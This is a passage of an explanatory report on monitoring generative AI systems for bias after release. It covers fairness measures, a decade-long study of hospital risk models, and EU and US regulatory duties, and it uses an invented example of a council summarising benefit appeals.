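# Monitoring generative AI systems for bias after release, when models change often and uses were never tested

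## Bias, performance gaps and the usual way of monitoring them

Bias monitoring means checking whether an AI system already in use works worse for some groups of people than for others. A hospital might monitor software that estimates which patients will fall ill after an operation, and a bank might monitor software that scores loan applicants. Laws and official guidance increasingly call for bias monitoring by providers (organisations that build a model or system and supply it to others) and deployers (organisations that use a system in their own work).

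The usual monitoring methods began with predictive models. A predictive model takes a fixed set of facts about a person and returns one number or decision, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Generative systems, such as assistants built on large language models, return free text, and people can ask them for almost anything. Their providers also change them often, sometimes without notice. Much of the difficulty in monitoring these systems comes from applying methods designed for predictive models.

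### What counts as bias

*Addressing Bias in Generative AI* (2025) defines bias as systematic error in how a model processes information that leads to favouritism towards certain groups or wrong assumptions about them. This is a reasonable account of causes, but bias defined this way is hard to monitor. An organisation that buys a system usually cannot observe the processing, and performance gaps between groups can open or close even when the model has not changed.

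For monitoring, it is more practical to define bias by what people receive. This definition covers both performance gaps and harmful differences in treatment. A performance gap is a difference in how well a system works for two groups of people, on a stated measure. Harmful differences in treatment can occur even when no answer contains a mistake. For example, an assistant might give bolder advice on salary negotiation when a user signs with a man's name than when the same user signs with a woman's. Both answers may be accurate and well written, so a count of errors would miss the problem.

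The words "on a stated measure" matter in the definition of a performance gap because the same model, on the same data, can show a gap on one measure and none on another.

### Three measures and why they disagree

For example, a lender might use a model to approve or refuse loans. Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, Ŷ = 1 means the loan is approved, S is the model's score, and A is the applicant's group, either a or b.

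The difference in favourable decisions compares approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The lender can compute this difference on the day of the decision, because it does not depend on who later repays. Demographic parity is the requirement that the difference be zero. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections to that requirement from earlier work. First, a lender could meet it by approving creditworthy applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, the requirement rules out even a model that predicts every repayment correctly.

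As an alternative, Hardt and his co-authors proposed comparing true positive rates, meaning the share of approvals among people who would in fact repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

The difference in calibration asks whether a score means the same thing in both groups. For each score s it is:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) − P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b)

If 70% of applicants with a score of 0.8 repay in group a and 80% do in group b, the gap at that score is minus ten percentage points. A loan officer who treats applicants with that score the same in both groups is misjudging at least one group.

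These measures can differ for the same model. Suppose groups a and b each have 100 loan applicants, of whom 40 in group a and 60 in group b would repay. A perfect model, which approves exactly those people, has a 20-point gap in favourable decisions to the disadvantage of group a, but no gap in true positive rates or calibration.

Real models make errors, and with errors the measures conflict in a less obvious way. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that estimates the likelihood that a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating went with a similar likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings belong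 together, because four quantities in any such tool obey one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who go on to reoffend. FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk. In the data that ProPublica released, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If both groups have a PPV of 65% and an FNR of 30%, values chosen for illustration, the equation gives an FPR of 39% for Black defendants and 24% for white defendants. Whatever the cutoff, if the PPVs match, some gap in error rates must remain.

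Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version of this result for scores. They required strict calibration, so that in each group, for example, 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 have the predicted outcome. They also required that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not have it do too. A score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups. It can approximately meet them only if the data are approximately one of those two cases.

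Somebody therefore has to choose between fairness measures, and that choice cannot be settled by statistics. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, and Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, concludes that practitioners must decide openly which trade-off suits the setting. In a monitoring programme, the timing of that decision also matters, because an organisation that tracks three measures and chooses among them afterwards can very often find one that appears stable.

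The equation also matters for monitoring because p, the rate of reoffending in a group, can change after release. If reoffending becomes more common in one group while PPV and FNR stay the same, the gap in false positive rates changes even though the model has not. A test before release therefore cannot establish what the gap will be later.

### The usual loop

The usual way to monitor for bias is to repeat the pre-release test on a schedule. Before release, the organisation computes its chosen measures for each group on test data, and the measured gap becomes the baseline for later comparisons. Once the model is in use, the organisation logs the inputs, score, decision and person's group for every case. It then waits for outcomes, which takes 30 days for a hospital predicting 30-day readmissions and can take years for a lender predicting defaults. Next, it computes each measure by group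 for the period, usually a month or a quarter, and compares the result with a limit set in advance. If the gap is outside the limit, somebody investigates and, in most cases, retrains or adjusts the model on recent data. The adjusted model gets a new baseline, and the process repeats.

Commercial software has automated much of this for years. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (2021) describes a tool that lets the user set a range of acceptable values for a bias measure before launch and schedule how often to recompute it, up to once an hour. At each run, the tool computes the measure on the newly logged cases, resamples those cases many times to get a 95% confidence interval, and checks whether the interval overlaps the acceptable range. It uses an interval because a value computed from a handful of cases can fall outside the range by chance.

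What an alert means depends on the range the user sets. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a test on a public census dataset in which the two groups already differed by about 20 points in their share of positive labels. To simulate a situation with no bias to detect, the developers set the acceptable range at plus or minus 1.1 times that difference, or roughly 22 points either way. This is a sensible way to test a change detector, but a monitor configured this way would never raise an alert about a 20-point gap as long as the gap did not grow. The monitor detects departures from the baseline, so someone has to judge beforehand whether the baseline itself is acceptable.

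The usual monitoring loop depends heavily on waiting for outcomes, which is its slow and expensive part. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, found that performance monitoring mostly means comparing predictions with the true outcomes once those are known. One substitute is to watch the distribution of the model's outputs and investigate when the share of high scores jumps. The higher scores may be correct, though. A later review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), notes that a shift in predictions is visible without outcomes but does not establish that the model has got worse.

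Even so, many organisations do not complete the full loop. According to *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, most studies in the audit literature evaluate a model at one point in time, although fairness can deteriorate after release while overall performance looks stable. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) ranks continuous monitoring as the strongest evidence of how a system behaves outside the laboratory, and recommends recalculating fairness measures regularly on recent data.

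### Ten years of quarterly checks

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), an unusually large study, followed the loop for a decade using the records of 1,739,666 surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. The team trained three models on cases from 2013, each to estimate a patient's risk of one event within 30 days of surgery: death, an unplanned return to hospital, or pneumonia. The models were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and they did not take race or ethnicity as an input. The team then applied the models to the cases from 2014 to 2023 and measured performance every quarter, comparing women with men and Black patients with White patients.

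Each model ran in two versions. The original stayed as it was in 2013. In the maintained version, a detector tracked calibration across the whole patient population and triggered a correction when it deteriorated. The corrections were mild. A procedure either kept the model or rescaled its risk estimates on recent cases, with a preference for the smallest change that helped. Over the decade, the mortality model was corrected twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Nobody looked at gaps between groups when deciding on a correction, and most organisations maintain such models the same way.

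The choice of measure already mattered in the 2013 test data. The pneumonia model classified women correctly 9 percentage points more often than men. But among patients who went on to develop pneumonia, the share it caught was 18 points lower for women than for men, a rough estimate because the test data included few such women. Both results follow from using the same cutoff for both sexes when women have fewer complications. The model flags fewer women, so it raises fewer false alarms about them but misses a larger share of the real cases. Its higher accuracy for women therefore doesn't show that it served them better.

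The gaps then moved, and the corrections did different things to different gaps.

| Gap | Original 2013 model | Model with corrections for the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, women and men, readmission | Widened | Returned to near its starting size |
| Accuracy, women and men, mortality | Widened | Widened less |
| Accuracy, women and men, pneumonia | Widened | Little or no effect |
| Accuracy, Black and White patients, pneumonia | Widened | Remained, although accuracy rose in both groups |
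| Calibration, women and men, pneumonia | Narrowed | Held steady, and so ended larger than in the original model |

The paper is slightly inconsistent about whether the corrections narrowed the gap in pneumonia accuracy between women and men. The statistical test showed no effect, but according to the discussion section, the corrections reduced the gap somewhat. The results for race are clearer. Accuracy for pneumonia fell for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. The corrections raised accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened between them.

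In the calibration row, updating the pneumonia model left a larger gap between men and women than not updating it would have. Without updates, the model stayed about as well calibrated for women as it had been in 2013 but got worse for men. This narrowed the gap, so the model became fairer by this measure without improving for either group. The updates restored calibration mainly for men, which kept the gap open. Davis and colleagues attribute this to the high proportion of men, about 91% of cases, which meant that a correction fitted to everyone was mostly fitted to men. The readmission model showed a similar pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant.

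For the same model, years and two groups, the calibration gap narrowed while the accuracy gap grew. Whether a monitoring report showed an improvement or a deterioration would therefore have depended on which of the two measures it used. Tracking only the gap is also not enough, because a shrinking gap is good news only if performance is rising for the worse-served group, and the difference between the groups doesn't show whether it is.

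The team left most racial groups out of the analysis because their numbers were too small once split by quarter. Native American and Alaskan Native patients had 11,396 operations between 2014 and 2023, or about 290 a quarter. If their complication rates were close to average, there would be about seven cases of pneumonia and three deaths a quarter. The dataset was national, with more than 1.5 million cases, and few deployers will ever have a better one.

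The paper describes the study as exploratory. It tested many trends without formally correcting for multiple comparisons, though it used a stricter significance threshold than usual. The patients were veterans, the models were of one type, and the study measured the quality of predictions but not what doctors did with them. These limits do little to weaken the basic finding that gaps that were stable or absent at release changed later, and that maintenance aimed at the average patient sometimes repaired them, sometimes did nothing and sometimes kept them open.

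It is hard to tell from the veterans' data why a gap moves. The cause is easier to isolate in property tax, where the outputs are frozen by design. Cook County, Illinois, assigns each home a taxable value and keeps it until the next reassessment, normally three years later. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, measured how the ratio of assessed value to sale price varied with the price of the home. In a fair system the ratio would be the same for all homes, giving a slope of zero. In the county's southern suburbs in 2017, the slope was −0.46. The ratio was much higher for cheap homes, so their owners paid too much tax relative to owners of expensive ones.

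Over the next five years, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of those neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. When a home's assessment is frozen, the ratio of assessment to price falls by half if the price doubles, but by only a fifth if the price rises by a quarter. The over-assessment of cheap homes therefore shrank, and the slope moved to −0.38 before the county had changed any assessments.

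The county's new machine-learning model removed about half of the distortion in Chicago in 2021, but it brought no detectable improvement in the slope when it reached the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu attributes most of the difference to the housing market. Rising prices in the suburbs had already corrected part of the distortion, and growth then stalled in the neighbourhoods where the model had learned to predict high values. Anyone who audited only one of the two deployments would have credited or blamed the model for the effects of the market.

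### Five assumptions

The loop copes with a changing population, at least in principle, since that is what it was built to catch. It does so by holding other things constant. Five assumptions do most of the work:

1. The model is fixed. It changes only when the organisation that monitors it decides to change it, so a baseline from last year describes the system in use today.
2. The use is fixed. The model does one known job, and the test before release covered that job.
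3. Right answers become known. Sooner or later each case acquires an outcome that shows whether the model was correct.
4. Groups are known. The record shows which group each person belongs to, or shows it for enough people to compute the measures.
5. Observations can be pooled over time. Cases from the same month or quarter are repeated measurements of one thing, and when a group is small the organisation can lengthen the period until it has enough of them.

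The veterans' study met these conditions about as well as any real setting could. The random forests only estimated three risks, and they changed only when the team's own procedure corrected them. Hospital records showed deaths and readmissions, and the team dropped the last three months of 2023 so that every patient had a full 30 days of follow-up. Patients had reported their own race and sex. There were about 40,000 operations to pool each quarter. Even under those conditions, the gaps changed in ways that nobody had planned for, and the smallest groups were no longer visible in the results.

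Practitioners report trouble at several of these points with generative systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collected their views through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Participants had difficulty "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" and setting a baseline, and they lacked reliable reference answers to compare outputs with. They also said that good measures differ from one use to the next, and that they often did not know who was using a system. These reports are weaker evidence than measurements of how much each obstacle distorts a result, but they come from people who have tried to monitor these systems.

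### A council and its letter-writing assistant

In an invented example, a city council buys a general-purpose AI assistant to help its staff draft letters to residents. Drafting letters is the assistant's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its documents and for which it assessed the system. Both the provider's bias tests and the council's trial before the purchase covered letters.

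Within a few months, staff in the benefits office find that the assistant is also good at summarizing long documents. They begin pasting in benefit appeals, letters in which residents contest a refused or reduced payment, and asking for a one-page summary. A case officer reads the summary first and turns to the full appeal when something seems to need a closer look. Nobody announces this new use, and it is untested because no bias test before release covered it.

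The assistant now handles 5,000 of these cases a week, of which about 200 (4%) come from residents writing in a second language. Their letters may put the main point late, or describe a change of circumstances in words a native speaker would not choose. The council would want to know whether summaries leave out the resident's ground of appeal more often in these 200 cases than in the other 4,800.

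The provider updates the underlying model about every eight weeks. In that time, the office processes some 40,000 appeals, about 1,600 of them from residents writing in a second language.

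## What laws and official guidance require

Few laws in force in December 2026 require anyone to keep checking a generative system for bias. The European Union has adopted the most extensive monitoring duty, but it has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The United States has no general law on the subject, only separate rules for hiring tools in one city, medical devices and the federal government's own systems. Most of these rules cover particular uses of a system, so they are hard to apply to a use that nobody assessed.

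### Which systems the European rules cover

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, and the others have uses set out in Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas, including education, employment and access to essential services. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities intend to use to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

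The list covers any system whose intended purpose includes a listed use. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that the list still covers a system if a person makes the final decision.

Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that do not materially influence the decision, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, and must document its reasoning before release and register the system. The European Commission says the exemption must be read narrowly. It never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or economic situation.

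### What providers and deployers will have to monitor

The AI Act's main monitoring duty is in Article 72. *Article 72*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, with effort proportionate to the risks. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider sets this out in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

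Article 72 does not mention bias, but the duty to look for it follows from the requirements that providers must keep meeting. One of these is to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases likely to harm people's safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. A provider probably could not demonstrate continuous compliance with that requirement without measuring how different groups fare. However, a provider could argue for a narrower reading, because the requirement is in Article 10, which covers training, validation and test data. Article 72 also does not specify which measure to use, which groups to compare, how large a gap calls for action or how often to check.

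The European Commission was originally due to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed the Commission's power to do so. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties start. The stated reason is to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. This has some merit, since a bank and a benefits office need different measures. But without a common format, two providers of similar systems may write plans that nobody can compare, and an authority will find it harder to show that a thin plan is inadequate.

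Deployers have a lighter duty. Paragraph 5 of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires them to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, inform the provider. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and tell both the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. They must also keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months. With an update every eight weeks, six months of logs cover about three versions, so a deployer that wants to compare this year's version with last year's will need to keep logs longer, as far as data protection law allows.

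Because the duty is based on the instructions, it has a gap for untested uses. Instructions for a letter-drafting tool will cover monitoring for errors in letters. If people also use the tool to summarize documents, the deployer could follow the instructions exactly and never check a summary. The 2026 amendments allow deployers to process sensitive data to detect bias, but the same provision explicitly creates no obligation to look for it.

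Under Article 73, providers must also report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so they can include discrimination. The European Commission opened a consultation on how to apply the rule (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of what a lender would have to report. Deployers who identify a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the distributor and the authorities.

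Incident reporting works best for failures that someone can identify in a single case. Bias in free-form answers may appear only as a pattern across thousands of cases that each look acceptable, and it goes unnoticed until someone measures the difference between groups. A provider that monitors less will therefore tend to have less to report.

### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, an EU amending law took effect and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU justified the delay by saying that technical standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and applying the rules anyway would have raised costs too much. These reasons are reasonable, since providers had little guidance on how to comply.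 But the delay gives public bodies and companies another 16 months to build generative systems into their work without these duties.

The postponement covers only three sections of one chapter. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which still applies from 2 August 2026. They probably have very little to apply to yet, though, because they concern high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems is among the postponed ones. Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that date.

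Under that exemption, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the start date can keep selling the same type and model with no new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they change. For other systems already on sale, when monitoring becomes compulsory depends on what counts as a significant change.

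### When an update counts as a new system

A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", the term the Act uses for high-risk systems generally. A change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment (the pre-release check that the system meets the requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment.

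Whether an update requires a new assessment depends partly on its effects, which the provider has to measure. Suppose an update leaves the average quality of summaries unchanged but doubles the rate at which they omit the main point of letters by second-language writers. There is a good argument that this affects compliance. A provider that tested only average quality would conclude that nothing important had changed and would not carry out a new assessment.

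The definition is hard to apply to systems sold before the start date. They never went through a conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no record of which changes the provider had planned. "Equivalent in substance" presumably means asking whether a change is big enough to matter for the requirements, but people could easily disagree about that for a language model that its provider replaces several times a year.

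Regulators can accommodate frequent updates by agreeing to them in advance. Under the AI Act, if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed a more detailed approach. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve plans for future changes, and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled device software.

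A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to market a device. The plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the measures and the results a new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that follows it without a new application. An update outside the plan generally needs a new review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

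For example, the maker of software that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol could require the company to compare the old and retrained versions on a test set kept out of training. The retrained version would have to detect at least as large a share of cases as the old one among women, among men and in each age group. If it did better on average but worse for patients over 80, the company could not release it under the plan.

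An FDA plan is attractive for bias monitoring because the manufacturer has to commit to its groups, measures and limits before it sees the results. But it also has to know what will change, and a company that builds on another firm's language model often learns little about the next version before it arrives. Such a company can still commit to tests and to the results that would make it reject the new version, but it cannot supply the first part of the plan, a description of the change.

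### When people find a use that nobody assessed

The legal definition of intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use described in the provider's instructions, technical documentation, sales materials and statements. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. It includes sensible and well-meant uses. For example, an employee who finds that a letter-writing assistant also summarises well, and uses it for that, is misusing it in this sense if the provider could have foreseen that use.

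Providers of high-risk systems must consider foreseeable misuse when they manage risks. But only a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so providers have a motive to describe that purpose narrowly.

Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promoted it. If the final version keeps this position, a widely marketed office assistant could count as high-risk, and its provider would then have to assess and monitor uses that nobody now tests. The provider could instead write clear exclusions into all its materials, but customers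 might go on using the assistant as before.

If the provider excludes high-risk uses, responsibility can pass to the deployer. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer counts as a system's provider if it changes the intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The deployer then takes on the provider's duties, including monitoring under Article 72, and the original provider is no longer responsible for that system.

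The original provider must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, this explicitly includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the obligation does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Deployers whose supplier excluded the use are the most likely to become providers under this rule, and they also have the weakest claim to the supplier's help.

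A deployer that has become a provider may have another route under paragraph 4 of the same article. That paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its AI models or other components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The exception for suppliers that ruled out high-risk use is worded to cover only paragraph 2, so the deployer could try to rely on paragraph 4. It is unclear whether that would work against a supplier that had forbidden the use.

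It is also unclear what counts as modifying an intended purpose. The Act defines the purpose by the provider's documents, which an employee does not alter by pasting a letter into a chat window. On a strict reading, a deployer might become a provider only when it formally adopts the new use, for instance by writing it into an office procedure. On a reading based on the rule's aim, an established practice that managers know about would be enough. The second reading seems more likely to protect the people affected, and a cautious deployer would plan for it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point.

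### What general-purpose models escape

The Act distinguishes between an AI system and the general-purpose model inside it. Article 72 applies to the provider of a high-risk system. The developer of a general-purpose model has different duties, which began to apply in August 2025. These include documenting the model, informing the companies that build on it, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content.

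Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate the models, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. According to A&O Shearman, Article 55 governs these reports, and the Commission's draft guidance on incidents does not cover them. A developer might well look at discrimination as part of this work, but no model developer has a specific duty to track, after release, whether its model works worse for some groups in the products built on it.

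When a developer updates a model, performance gaps between groups can change on the same day in every product that uses it. Each provider of a high-risk system then has to discover the change separately, with its own data and often with few users from the smaller groups. The developer could run one large test for all of them but doesn't have to, which is a serious omission for bias monitoring. The written agreements required by Article 25(4) are the main legal means of passing on information about such changes. The 2026 amendments strengthened these agreements somewhat by allowing authorities to fine breaches of that paragraph.

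### The United States

The best-known American bias audit is New York City's. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor computes an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two:

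impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the results, which is supposed to put pressure on the employer. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it does not prohibit the use of a tool with a ratio of 0.3.

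The audit does not fit generative systems very well. The law covers tools that produce "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assist or replace human judgement. An assistant that writes a paragraph about each candidate may fall outside the law. Audits are also yearly regardless of updates, and a model can change several times between them.

As passed, Colorado's 2024 AI law went further. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Deployers were to assess each high-risk system once a year and within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification, which would have linked at least some assessments to updates. Before the law took effect, the legislature postponed its start from February to 30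 June 2026 to allow time to rewrite it. The 2024 text is therefore an unreliable guide to what Colorado requires in December 2026, and deployers there would need to check the current statute.

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which Rao and colleagues cite for the government's continuous monitoring requirements. It covers federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place. They must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them for declining performance and adverse effects, and stop using those that do not comply, although senior officials can grant waivers. The memorandum kept much of the structure of the 2024 policy it replaced but dropped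 that policy's separate requirements on equity and algorithmic discrimination, so agencies have less direction to compare effects across groups.

This fits a wider change in federal policy. US civil rights law has long recognised disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification, even if unintentionally. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. He argued in the order that liability for unequal results pushes employers to consider race to protect themselves, contrary to the principle of treating people as individuals. Defenders of disparate-impact liability reply that intent is hard to prove even with human decision-makers, and that with software the only evidence is often a comparison of outcomes.

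The second argument seems stronger on whether to monitor. Measuring a gap does not commit anyone to a quota, and an organisation that has not measured cannot tell a harmless difference from a defect. But the order weakens the incentive to measure. An employer that finds a gap creates a record that a claimant could use, and federal agencies are now less likely to ask for one. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

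### The state of official guidance

None of these rules explains how to monitor a generative system, and the nearest thing to federal guidance on the subject mostly records what is missing. This is the work by Rao and colleagues, which the US standards institute, NIST, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It creates no duties. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies attended its workshops, and the team sorted their remarks, together with excerpts from the literature, into six categories of monitoring:

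| Category | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure |
| Human factors | Whether people get transparent, high-quality results |
| Security | Whether the system withstands attacks and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether its wider effects on people are good |

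Bias has no category of its own. One participant's question about how to keep some groups from suffering a disproportionate share of adverse events appears under large-scale impacts. A difference between groups in the quality of summaries would fit just as well under functionality or human factors. An organisation that assigned one team to each category could easily leave nobody responsible for performance gaps.

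Frequent change creates difficulties beyond keeping up with vendors' releases. Participants asked how to keep documentation current as systems change. One paper Rao's team reviewed warns that standards written now are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. Another expresses doubt that human reviewers can keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. Participants were unsure how to combine human review with automated grading.

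Basic monitoring methods are still missing. Participants reported having no standards to monitor against. They wanted agreed thresholds at which a deviation from the baseline would trigger a review, and some said their organisations had no clear plan for what to do once a monitor found an anomaly. AI incident databases are hard to combine because each applies its own criteria. How often to monitor is also an open question, although New York has already settled on once a year.

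If the standards are late partly because nobody yet has methods to standardise, the EU's 16-month delay may not be long enough. But participants also complained that companies had few requirements or incentives to worry about harm to people outside the company, and that customers might not pay for monitoring. A duty with a fixed date would give providers a reason to develop the methods, which weakens the case for waiting until they exist.

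### What the council would have to do

Suppose the council with the letter-writing assistant is in an EU country and the high-risk rules apply in full. While staff use the assistant only to draft routine letters, it is probably not high-risk. Once the benefits office starts using it to summarise appeals, that use falls within the area covered by point 5(a). This is so even though the council has already made a first decision on each claim, because the European Commission treats point 5(a) as covering eligibility checks that confirm or correct an earlier decision.

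The next step is to check whether the use is exempt. The draft guidelines include a similar example, a system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. The Commission considers it exempt because it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. In another example, a tool that summarises a conversation with an applicant is exempt as long as the official was present and can check the summary.

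The council's officers, by contrast, open the full appeal only when the summary gives them a reason to, so the summary helps determine which appeals get a proper reading. If it leaves out a resident's ground of appeal, the officer may have no reason to look for it. In its draft guidelines, the Commission classifies a similar system, which flags applications for further investigation, as high-risk because the flag influences what happens to the applicant. The exemption would therefore probably not apply to the council's summaries.

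The council could try to qualify for the exemption by requiring officers to read every appeal in full. At ten minutes each, 5,000 appeals a week would take more than 830 hours, the full-time work of over 20 people, and use up much of the time the assistant saves. Qualifying would also end the Article 72 duty to monitor without addressing the gap, since an officer who has just read a misleading summary may read the appeal less carefully.

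If the use is high-risk, the division of duties depends on what the company that supplies the assistant has written about it.

| The supplier's materials | Who counts as provider | What this means for the council |
|---|---|---|
| Present the assistant as suitable for nearly any office task | The supplier | Monitors according to the instructions, keeps logs, reports risks and incidents |
| Describe letter drafting only and do not mention high-risk uses | Probably the council | Must run its own Article 72 monitoring, with a right to documentation and test access |
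| Clearly forbid turning the assistant into a high-risk system | Probably the council | Has the same monitoring duty, but no right to help under Article 25(2) |

The last case is the worst for the council. It would have to monitor the system throughout its lifetime while another company kept changing it, and the council might have no right to learn what had changed. Realistically, it would have to negotiate access, switch to a supplier that accepted the use, or stop summarising appeals.

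In December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require the council or its supplier to do any of this, though equality and data protection law already apply to the council's decisions. If the office keeps using the same assistant, the Act may not apply to it until the assistant's design changes significantly after 2 December 2027. An assistant updated every eight weeks would change about 17 times between that date and the final deadline for public authorities in August 2030, and somebody would have to judge each time whether the change was significant.

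None of the American rules whose current terms are clear would require a US city council to monitor the summaries. New York's law covers hiring and promotion, the FDA's rules cover medical devices, and M-25-21 binds only federal agencies. A federal benefits office that used summaries in the same way would have to decide whether a one-page summary is a principal basis for the decision when an officer reads it first and often reads nothing else.

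## Finding out what the system is used for

An organisation can monitor only the uses it knows about. In the usual monitoring loop, nobody had to look for uses, because a model that predicts hospital readmissions does nothing else. With a general-purpose assistant, staff can start a new use in an afternoon without telling anyone. The organisation therefore has to look for uses before it chooses groups and measures, and it has to repeat the search.

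### How uses spread and shift

Staff often start using generative AI before their employer has officially adopted it. For *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in March 2025. In the UK, 55% had used generative AI at work, but only 36% said that their organisation had adopted AI. In the EU, the figures were 65% and 19%. UK use had risen from 22% in the team's 2023 survey. More than 70% of users wrote emails with it, and more than half used it to read, review or edit documents, so a benefits office that uses it to summarise appeals would be quite ordinary. The respondents came from an online panel and are probably keener on technology than their colleagues, which may inflate both the share of users and the gap between use and official adoption.

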